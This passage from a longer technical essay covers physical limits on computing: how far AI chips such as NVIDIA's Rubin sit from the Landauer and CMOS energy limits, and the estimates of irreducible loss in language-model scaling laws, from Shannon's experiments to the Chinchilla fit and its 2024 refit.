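Other physical limits apply to computers whether or not they erase anything. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can change state. A system with energy *E* above its lowest possible level can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* distinguishable states per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one electronvolt, that is about 10¹⁵ states per second.

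The Bekenstein bound limits the information that a sphere of radius *R* containing total energy *E* can store to 2π*ER*/*ħc* nats, where *ħ* is the Planck constant divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. One kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere can therefore hold at most about 10⁴² bits. Only black holes are known to reach the bound.

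## How far AI chips are from their energy limits

The newest AI chips would have to become a few million times more energy-efficient to reach the Landauer limit. Today's chip technology will probably stop improving well before that, at 50 to 1,000 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Both figures are for energy used per operation, and AI systems can also improve by doing more with each operation.

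### Operations per joule in 2026

An AI model's calculations consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. Engineers count each multiplication or addition as one floating-point operation (FLOP) and measure a chip's energy efficiency in FLOP per joule. This efficiency depends on the number format. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller and uses much less energy. 4-bit numbers are precise enough for many AI calculations.

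NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, calls its newest data-centre model Rubin. The specifications for NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, a server with eight of these chips, give 280 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and a power of about 24 kilowatts. That is 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, counting the power for the rest of the server. The chip alone draws 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models, draws 700 watts, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports. The table gives trillions of FLOP per joule:

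| Chip | Power counted | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Whole server, 3 kW per chip | 1.3 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Rubin | Chip alone, 2.3 kW | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Jalapeño | Chip alone, 0.7 kW | – | 4.9 | 19.1 |

These are peak rates, and real workloads usually run below them. Manufacturers also advertise higher "sparse" rates, which include operations the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on that basis, compared with the 35 quadrillion used here.

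### Converting the Landauer limit

Converting the room-temperature limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule to FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought assumed about ten for operations on 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding the limit to 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimated that chips in early 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is below the maximum by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

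Forethought did not specify a number format for the 10¹³ figure, but the format makes little difference. With 8-bit numbers and ten bit erasures per operation, Rubin is 6.7 orders of magnitude from the limit. With 4-bit numbers, it performs twice as many operations per joule, but each operation should erase about half as many bits, so the distance is about the same.

The number of erasures matters more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that even a highly optimized chip must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erased one bit, the results would be:

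| Erasures per 4-bit FLOP | Limit (FLOP per joule) | Orders of magnitude above Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 |

Fewer erasures are also possible in principle. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion operations but involves only 34 million input numbers. A computer that erased only the 8-bit inputs, once each, would erase about 0.002 bits per operation, though it would need reversible logic to clear the intermediate results. Forethought's figure of ten erasures per operation is therefore a rough estimate for ordinary, irreversible chips, not a physical minimum.

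### Noise, wires and memory

Nearly all current processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors represent bits as electric charge. Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs for modern chips. The table compares them with the Landauer limit for one bit (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1–100 | 35 thousand to 35 million |
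| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 600 | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | about 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

Thermal noise makes part of this energy unavoidable in an irreversible chip. If an energy barrier *E* separates a 0 from a 1, random motion carries the bit over it with a probability of roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*) at each opportunity. A chip with 80 billion transistors and a clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ such opportunities per second. Keeping errors below one per second requires a barrier of about 46*kT*, which is 67 times the Landauer limit.

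The wires between transistors use even more energy. Charging and discharging a wire of capacitance *C* at voltage *V* turns *CV*² of energy into heat. Ho and colleagues estimate that the typical wire for each transistor in NVIDIA's H100 chip of 2022 is 240 nanometres long. A wire of that length has a capacitance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ farads, so at 0.7 volts it gives off 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007.

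Lowering the voltage would save energy, which falls with the square of the voltage, but transistors need enough voltage to switch off properly. At room temperature, an ideal conventional transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current by a factor of ten. At the theoretical minimum supply voltage of 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the savings. Other researchers they cite found that circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, below which extra leakage outweighs the savings. By another estimate, the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, which would only halve the energy used in the wires.

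Moving data to and from memory uses the most energy. Reading one 16-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it, so chip designers try to use each number many times before fetching another.

### The Ho–Erdil–Besiroglu model

Ho and colleagues combined the energy for switching transistors and charging wires into an estimate of the highest efficiency that CMOS can reach. The energy per operation is

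$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

They gave each quantity a range of plausible values for a fully optimized chip that works with 4-bit numbers:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch, *Q*_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per operation, *N*_T | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire, *C*_L | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length, *L* | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
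| Wires charged per operation, *N* | 30 to 3,000 |
| Supply voltage, *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower transistor figure comes from a known 4-bit multiplier design that needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. The upper figure allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. Real chips have far more overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though many of them serve other purposes.

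If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and the limit is 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Their figure is lower because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in each draw.

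To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in schoolbook multiplication. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Their range of 50 to 1,000 times covers about one standard deviation either way. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside that range.

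The conversion between formats is uncertain. On Rubin, a 16-bit operation takes about nine times as much energy as a 4-bit one, rather than the 16 times used in the conversion. With Rubin's ratio, the H100's headroom would be about 380 instead of 207.

The model leaves out leakage current. Ho and colleagues calculated that in a chip the size of the H100, older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts, and the fin-shaped ones that replaced them as little as 0.01 watts. The model also leaves out main memory, since its wire lengths cover only the arithmetic circuits, and this omission is more serious. Fetching one 4-bit number from memory today takes as much energy as 94,000 operations would at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Unless memory also becomes far more energy-efficient, whole systems will stop well short of the model's limit.

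This limit applies only to digital, irreversible chips that represent bits as charge and keep memory separate from logic. It does not cover optical connections, carbon nanotubes or circuits that compute inside memory, any of which might allow higher efficiency.

### Real gains and narrower numbers

In 16-bit arithmetic, newer chips are less than twice as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100, while the estimated limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of computing costs, gives 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations for NVIDIA's B200 of 2024, or 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Meta's MTIA 400 reaches 2.5 × 10¹², according to the specifications in The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. That is 1.8 times the H100's efficiency, so the estimated limit is still about 116 times higher.

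Jalapeño's 4-bit figure is almost 14 times the H100's 16-bit figure, but it is no closer to the limit, because in the model, the narrower format alone accounts for a factor of 16. Jalapeño is still about 250 times below the 4-bit limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% a year in 2026. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while power doubled only about every 15 years. Those two rates imply that efficiency rose about 55% a year.

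Much of the gain in 16-bit efficiency came early. *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives 14.14 joules per trillion operations for a chip from 2016 and 1.28 for one from 2020, an 11-fold improvement. During that time NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Over the next four years, efficiency improved another 2.9-fold. From the B200 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency appears to have fallen by about a quarter.

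Rubin's designers concentrated on narrower number formats, where efficiency did improve. NVIDIA's previous flagship, Blackwell Ultra, performs 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at 1,400 watts. Rubin performs about 42% more 4-bit operations per joule, a gain that does not come from a change of format.

Advertised gains often combine improvements in the chip with a switch to lower-precision numbers. Meta says that computing speed rises 25-fold from its MTIA 300 chip to the MTIA 500, but it compares 8-bit operations on the older chip with 4-bit operations on the newer one. At 8 bits, speed rises 8.3-fold and power roughly doubles, so efficiency rises about fourfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of NVIDIA's progress, because mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4 nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

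Using numbers with fewer bits saves energy if the model still works well, but these savings will run out, since 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more before reaching 1 bit. NVIDIA is already adding another method. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a talk in which the company presented Rubin's ability to skip near-zero values as the next step after 4-bit arithmetic.

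If efficiency at a fixed format keeps rising by 40% a year, chips will achieve the remaining 116-fold improvement in about 14 years. The model's uncertainty is a factor of five either way, which could make that about five years shorter or longer. Reaching Forethought's estimate of the Landauer limit from the 2025 level would take about 44 years at the same rate and would require a different technology.

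Energy has not been the main cost of AI computing so far. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. As chips get cheaper, electricity will make up more of the cost, and the efficiency limit will then determine how cheap computing can become.

### Getting more from each operation

A limit on FLOP per joule does not determine how many operations a task needs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

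NVIDIA says its Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) per megawatt as its earlier GB200 systems, although 4-bit operations per joule have only about doubled. The tenfold figure applies to favourable conditions. Better use of the hardware can account for the difference, because chips often wait for data, and faster memory and connections raise output without adding arithmetic capacity.

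Models also improve. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measured models' accuracy per joule on chat and reasoning questions, using various NVIDIA chips. From April 2024 to August 2025, accuracy tended to rise and energy use to fall over successive generations of models and hardware. Unlike FLOP per joule, this measure has no known physical maximum, because nobody knows the least computation a correct answer requires.

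### The brain as a reference point

Forethought estimated how much further AI software could improve by comparing it with the human brain. It put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP and assumed, before GPT-6 existed, that OpenAI would train that model with 10²⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, this gap suggests that software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient.

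The essay argues that the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Evolution is also a blind search constrained by biology. Forethought estimated that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

This estimate depends heavily on how much computation the brain does. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP over about 30 years implies 10¹⁵ operations per second. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses 10¹⁸, a thousand times higher. At that rate, a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁷ operations, and the first five orders of magnitude shrink to two.

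The same uncertainty affects comparisons of energy efficiency. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second on about 25 watts, it performs 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, about 2,000 times as many as Jalapeño at 4 bits. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it is only about twice as efficient as the chip. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so both figures depend on how many FLOP it would take to imitate them.

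The lifetime total also omits evolution, which shaped the brain's structure before any individual began to learn. A model that starts from random numbers has no such advantage, so better software may not be able to close the whole gap. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but the 13 orders of magnitude are not strictly a theoretical limit, because nobody has derived a maximum efficiency for learning from physics or mathematics.

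### More chips and more energy

Total computation can also grow by producing more chips. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply another 3,000-fold. Together these increases give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

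Even without a larger energy supply, CMOS chips could do far more computation than today's AI uses. Ho and colleagues calculated that, at the efficiency limit they estimated for 16-bit arithmetic, a year of the world's energy use would power about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Forethought expressed its totals in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were additional computing power:

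| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology | about 2 with today's technology, 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

With chips near the Landauer limit, the total is 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 using all the Sun's energy. Software accounts for more than half of the Earth total and is the only part not based on a physical calculation. The essay is presented as a rough research note, with less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

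## The irreducible term in language-model loss

Language models learn by predicting text, which is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. The average penalty for these errors is a theoretical limit set by the text rather than by chips or energy. The best-known estimate is 1.69 nats per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A later analysis of the same experiments gave about 1.82. Both figures are extrapolations, and it is unclear how closely either matches the true unpredictability of text.

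### Training loss and entropy

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that follows had probability *q*, the penalty is −ln *q*, which is 0.69 nats for a probability of 50% and 4.6 nats for 1%. The training loss is the average penalty over many tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this average.

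Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three words can follow:

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Model's penalty | Penalty using the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 50% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| sofa | 25% | 20% | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| floor | 25% | 10% | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Average | | | 1.16 | 1.04 |

The averages weight each word by its true probability. A model that used the true probabilities would still have an average penalty of 1.04 nats, which is the entropy of the next word. The model in the table has an average penalty 0.12 nats higher because it assigns too high a probability to "mat".

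In general, if the true probabilities are *p*ᵢ and the model's are *q*ᵢ, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. In real text the probabilities depend on what came before, so both terms are averages over all contexts. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains, the split is exact for any model, and the entropy term is the loss of the best possible predictor.

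The limit applies only to text that is new to the model, because a model can predict a passage it has memorized with almost no loss. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) estimated the entropy of individual tokens and found that models trained to bring their loss close to these estimates, but not below them, did better on new text.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a word does not show how much of it comes from the entropy of the language and how much from the model. Researchers have therefore estimated the entropy indirectly, first by asking people to predict text and later by extrapolating the losses of trained models.

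### Shannon's guessing experiments

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character of a passage until they got it right. He used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits per character.

The guess counts give an upper bound on the text's entropy. An identical twin of the subject, who always made the same guesses, could reconstruct the text from the counts, so the counts must contain at least as much information as the text. If a subject needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%, the counts have an entropy of 1.02 bits, so the text has at most 1.02 bits per character. The counts also give a lower bound.

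For subjects who had read the preceding 100 characters, the bounds on the entropy of English were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as about 1 bit, which makes English roughly 80% redundant.

### Scaling laws with and without a floor

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that language-model loss followed power laws with no constant term. For a model with *N* parameters, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the law as

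$$L = \left(\frac{N}{1.47 \times 10^{14}}\right)^{-0.070}$$

Under this equation, each doubling of the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, and the loss approaches zero as the model grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but wrote that it "must eventually level off" because language has non-zero entropy. Their law for computation also eventually predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, so at least one of the laws had to fail before the two crossed. They conjectured that the loss at the crossing was a rough estimate of the entropy per token. Their estimate of where the crossing lay was uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction.

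Henighan and colleagues added a constant to the law for images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted the constant, which they called the irreducible loss, as the entropy of the data, and the rest as the KL divergence. Their image models predicted one colour value at a time. The table applies their fitted laws to a model with one billion parameters:

| Image size | Irreducible loss per token | Remaining loss per token | Remaining loss per image |
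|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 nats | 0.02 nats | about 4 nats |
| 16 × 16 | 2.64 | 0.04 | about 28 |
| 32 × 32 | 2.20 | 0.12 | about 360 |

On the smallest images, the model is already close to the fitted floor. Fits based on model size and on computation gave nearly the same floors for the images, such as 3.12 and 3.13 for the smallest. For mathematics problems the floors differed more, at 0.28 and 0.14, possibly because of a training setting that usually worsens results early in a run and improves them later.

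Henighan and colleagues did not give a value for the irreducible loss on language, because even the largest models available in 2020 did not allow "a meaningful estimate for the entropy of natural language".

### The Chinchilla law

The first widely used estimate for language came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the equation

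$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains when both are infinite. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

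Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about as much computation as that of an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The equation gives the following losses in nats per token:

| Model | *E* | Size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
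| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times Chinchilla's parameters and data | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and data | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

*E* makes up 87% of Chinchilla's loss. The model in the last row would need about 10,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla. Its total loss would be less than 10% lower, but the part above *E* would be 75% lower. Similarly, when a motor is already close to 100% efficient, a small increase in efficiency means a large percentage reduction in the energy it wastes.

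Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that *E* "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the 1.69 figure this way.

### The 2024 refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, recovering each loss to within about 0.01. After excluding five outliers, they obtained *E* = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

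The original estimate was wrong mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding made the published equation even less accurate, since changing *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

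The table compares the original equation, with its unrounded constants, to the refit:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Original loss | Refitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The equations agree for a small model but diverge as models grow, because the refit has a higher *E* and a data term that shrinks faster. The 7% increase in *E* also lowers Chinchilla's reducible loss by about 30%, from 0.23 to 0.16 nats.

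Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a very narrow confidence interval for how model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a new extraction of the chart's data. The resulting interval was more than 40 times as wide as the original and agreed closely with the refit.

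Some uncertainty remains even with better fitting. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on the reconstructed Chinchilla data and three other datasets, then searched for other constants that matched each dataset at least as well. When they extended these equations to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two equations within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

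*E* describes models of infinite size, so estimating it requires an even longer extrapolation. The standard error of 0.03 measures how much *E* changes when researchers refit the same equation to random resamples of the runs. It doesn't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

### Which part of the loss follows a power law

Loss falls more slowly in very large models than a pure power law predicts. A floor would explain this, but Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, offer another explanation. They divide the loss into three parts using the rank of the correct token, which is its place in the model's list of candidates from most to least probable.

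Let *p*ₑ be the share of cases in which *e* other tokens rank above the correct one, and *Q*ₑ the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token in those cases. Let *C* be the sum of the *Q*ₑ values, and *q*ₑ = *Q*ₑ/*C*. The loss is then exactly

$$L = -\sum_e p_e \ln p_e + \sum_e p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{q_e} - \ln C$$

The first term, called error-entropy, is low when the model nearly always ranks the correct token first. The second, self-alignment, measures how far the model's probabilities are from how often the correct token actually falls at each rank. The third depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the correct token ranks first in 60% of cases, second in 25% and third in 15%, and the model's typical probabilities for those ranks are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.10. The three terms are then 0.94, 0.02 and −0.05, which sum to a loss of 0.91 nats.

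Yan and colleagues measured these terms for 32 models on Wikipedia articles, web pages and computer code. Only error-entropy consistently fell as a power of model size, and in 10 of 12 comparisons it followed a power law more closely than the total loss did. It accounted for nearly 90% of the three terms' combined magnitude in small models, but its share declined in larger models. Yan and colleagues conclude that the decline in total loss slows because the other two terms do not shrink.

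Error-entropy still has a floor above zero, because when several tokens could reasonably come next, even a perfect model will not always rank the correct one first. Yan and colleagues fitted error-entropy only with a pure power law, which has no floor, and did not estimate where it would level off.

### What *E* depends on

Hoffmann and colleagues defined the limit *E* for a particular text mixture, tokenizer and maximum context length. Changing any of these changes *E*.

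The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, affects only the units in which loss is measured. A text with an entropy of 0.55 bits per character has 1.52 nats per token when tokens average four characters and 1.91 when they average five. This difference is larger than the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss.

The irreducible term depends on the training text because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others. Chinchilla's data were mostly web pages and books, with some news, code and Wikipedia articles. The models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) were trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, so the researchers had to fit new constants. Zhong and colleagues found that children's stories have lower entropy than other fiction, and that poetry has higher entropy.

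More information also reduces a predictor's uncertainty. In the example of the cat, suppose it is clear from an earlier paragraph that the house has no sofa. The remaining options are "mat", with probability two-thirds, and "floor", with one-third, so the entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.64 nats. Knowledge from outside the text has the same effect. For example, a model with no record of a football match can predict the score in a report much better if it can look up the result.

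*E* could also be higher than the true entropy. Henighan and colleagues assume that an infinitely large transformer, the design behind most language models, could learn the distribution of the data exactly. If there are patterns that no transformer can learn, however large, *E* includes the extra loss from missing them. For instance, when a page gives two very long numbers followed by their product, the digits of the product have no entropy, but a model that can't do the multiplication still has to guess them.

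### *E* in bits per character

Converting *E* to bits per character allows a rough comparison with Shannon's experiments. One nat is 1.44 bits, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the average token in common tokenizers has four to five characters.

| Estimate | Nats per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, original fit | 1.69 | 0.49–0.61 |
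| *E*, 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Chinchilla's loss, from the original law | 1.94 | 0.56–0.70 |
| Loss of a 2024 model on short fiction | 2.56 | 0.74–0.92 |
| Shannon, 1951 | – | 0.6–1.3 |

Both values of *E* are around or below the bottom of Shannon's range. They are compatible with his results because his subjects saw only 100 characters of context, while language models can use thousands. The texts also differ, since Shannon removed punctuation and capital letters, and Chinchilla's data included computer code.

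The figure for fiction comes from Zhong and colleagues, who ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. They assume three to four characters per token, which gives 0.9–1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's 1 bit. They also made an estimate without predicting words, by treating a story as a tree, divided at random into at most four parts, each of which divides again until only single tokens remain. The random choices in the tree have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the structure of a story therefore accounts for much of its entropy. The match between the two estimates could also be a coincidence, since the number of ways to divide a text is a different quantity from the uncertainty about its words.

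*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.77 bits per character for human prose without using a language model. The method counts which characters follow each sequence of earlier ones and ignores sequences that are too rare. At four to five characters per token, this is 2.1–2.7 nats per token, which is higher than Chinchilla's loss. No real model can have a lower average loss than a perfect predictor of the same text, so the two figures must describe different quantities. The counting method probably also misses long-range patterns, because long sequences rarely repeat.

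Another approach is to measure a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Scheibner and colleagues found that for long contexts this entropy closely matched the loss in three of the four models they tested. An imperfect model could show this match as well as a perfect one. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is right about the average uncertainty but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

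*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that, in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, entropy during text generation also did not match loss on human text. The mismatch was hardly smaller in larger models.

### Longer contexts and a possible entropy of zero

Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fitted a decline proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of characters. If that decline continued, the entropy per character would approach zero, and a reader with enough of the preceding text could predict the next character almost with certainty.

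Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On web pages, the loss kept falling over the whole range, though much more slowly than Hilberg's formula would give. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. On poetry, the loss seemed to level off. The measured losses are upper bounds on the entropy, so they can't rule out Hilberg's conclusion.

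One possible explanation is that a text gradually reveals a constant feature, such as its topic or style. If so, Scheibner and colleagues say, the entropy left once the reader has identified this feature must be less than half a bit per character, at least for some kinds of text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to a reader's remaining uncertainty about the grammar behind the text, and compares this theory with measurements of the same kind. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed trend may not continue in longer texts.

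The floor *E* therefore depends on the length of the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Hoffmann and colleagues define *E* as the average entropy over every position in the window, including the first few tokens, which have hardly any context. A longer window lowers this average because those first tokens make up a smaller share of the text and later tokens have more context.

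### Scaling exponents from language statistics

The way entropy falls with context may also determine how quickly loss approaches the floor. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent for training data from two measurable properties of text:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, in proportion to *n*^(−*β*). This *β* is different from the one in the Chinchilla law.
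2. With *D* training tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√*D*. The model can therefore learn to use only the tokens within a distance proportional to *D*^(1/(2*β*)).
3. The entropy of the next token, given the *n* tokens before it, exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to *n*^(−*γ*).
4. If the model quickly learns everything within the usable distance, its loss exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to *D*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

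For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, Cagnetta and colleagues measured *γ* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.19. Ten times as much data extends the usable distance 3.7-fold and reduces the excess loss by 36%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.14. On both datasets, models they trained from scratch improved at close to the calculated rate, even though they had not used those results to choose the exponent.

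*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling laws from language. It starts from Zipf's law, which describes how word frequency falls from the most common words to the rarest, and works out how a text's vocabulary grows with its length. Both derivations suggest that the rate of improvement depends partly on the text. It may also depend on the model's design, since Cagnetta and colleagues note that another type of network learns some artificial languages from less data than transformers need.

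Their tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000 at once. They also measured *γ* by fitting a power law without a constant, so *γ* describes how quickly the entropy falls but not the value at which it levels off.

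## Does a floor on loss mean a ceiling on capability?

The irreducible loss limits how well a language model can predict text, but does not by itself limit what the model can do. A tiny fall in average loss can accompany a large gain in ability, and developers also train models for goals other than prediction. Other limits may still apply, but they don't follow from the entropy of text.

### The case for a ceiling

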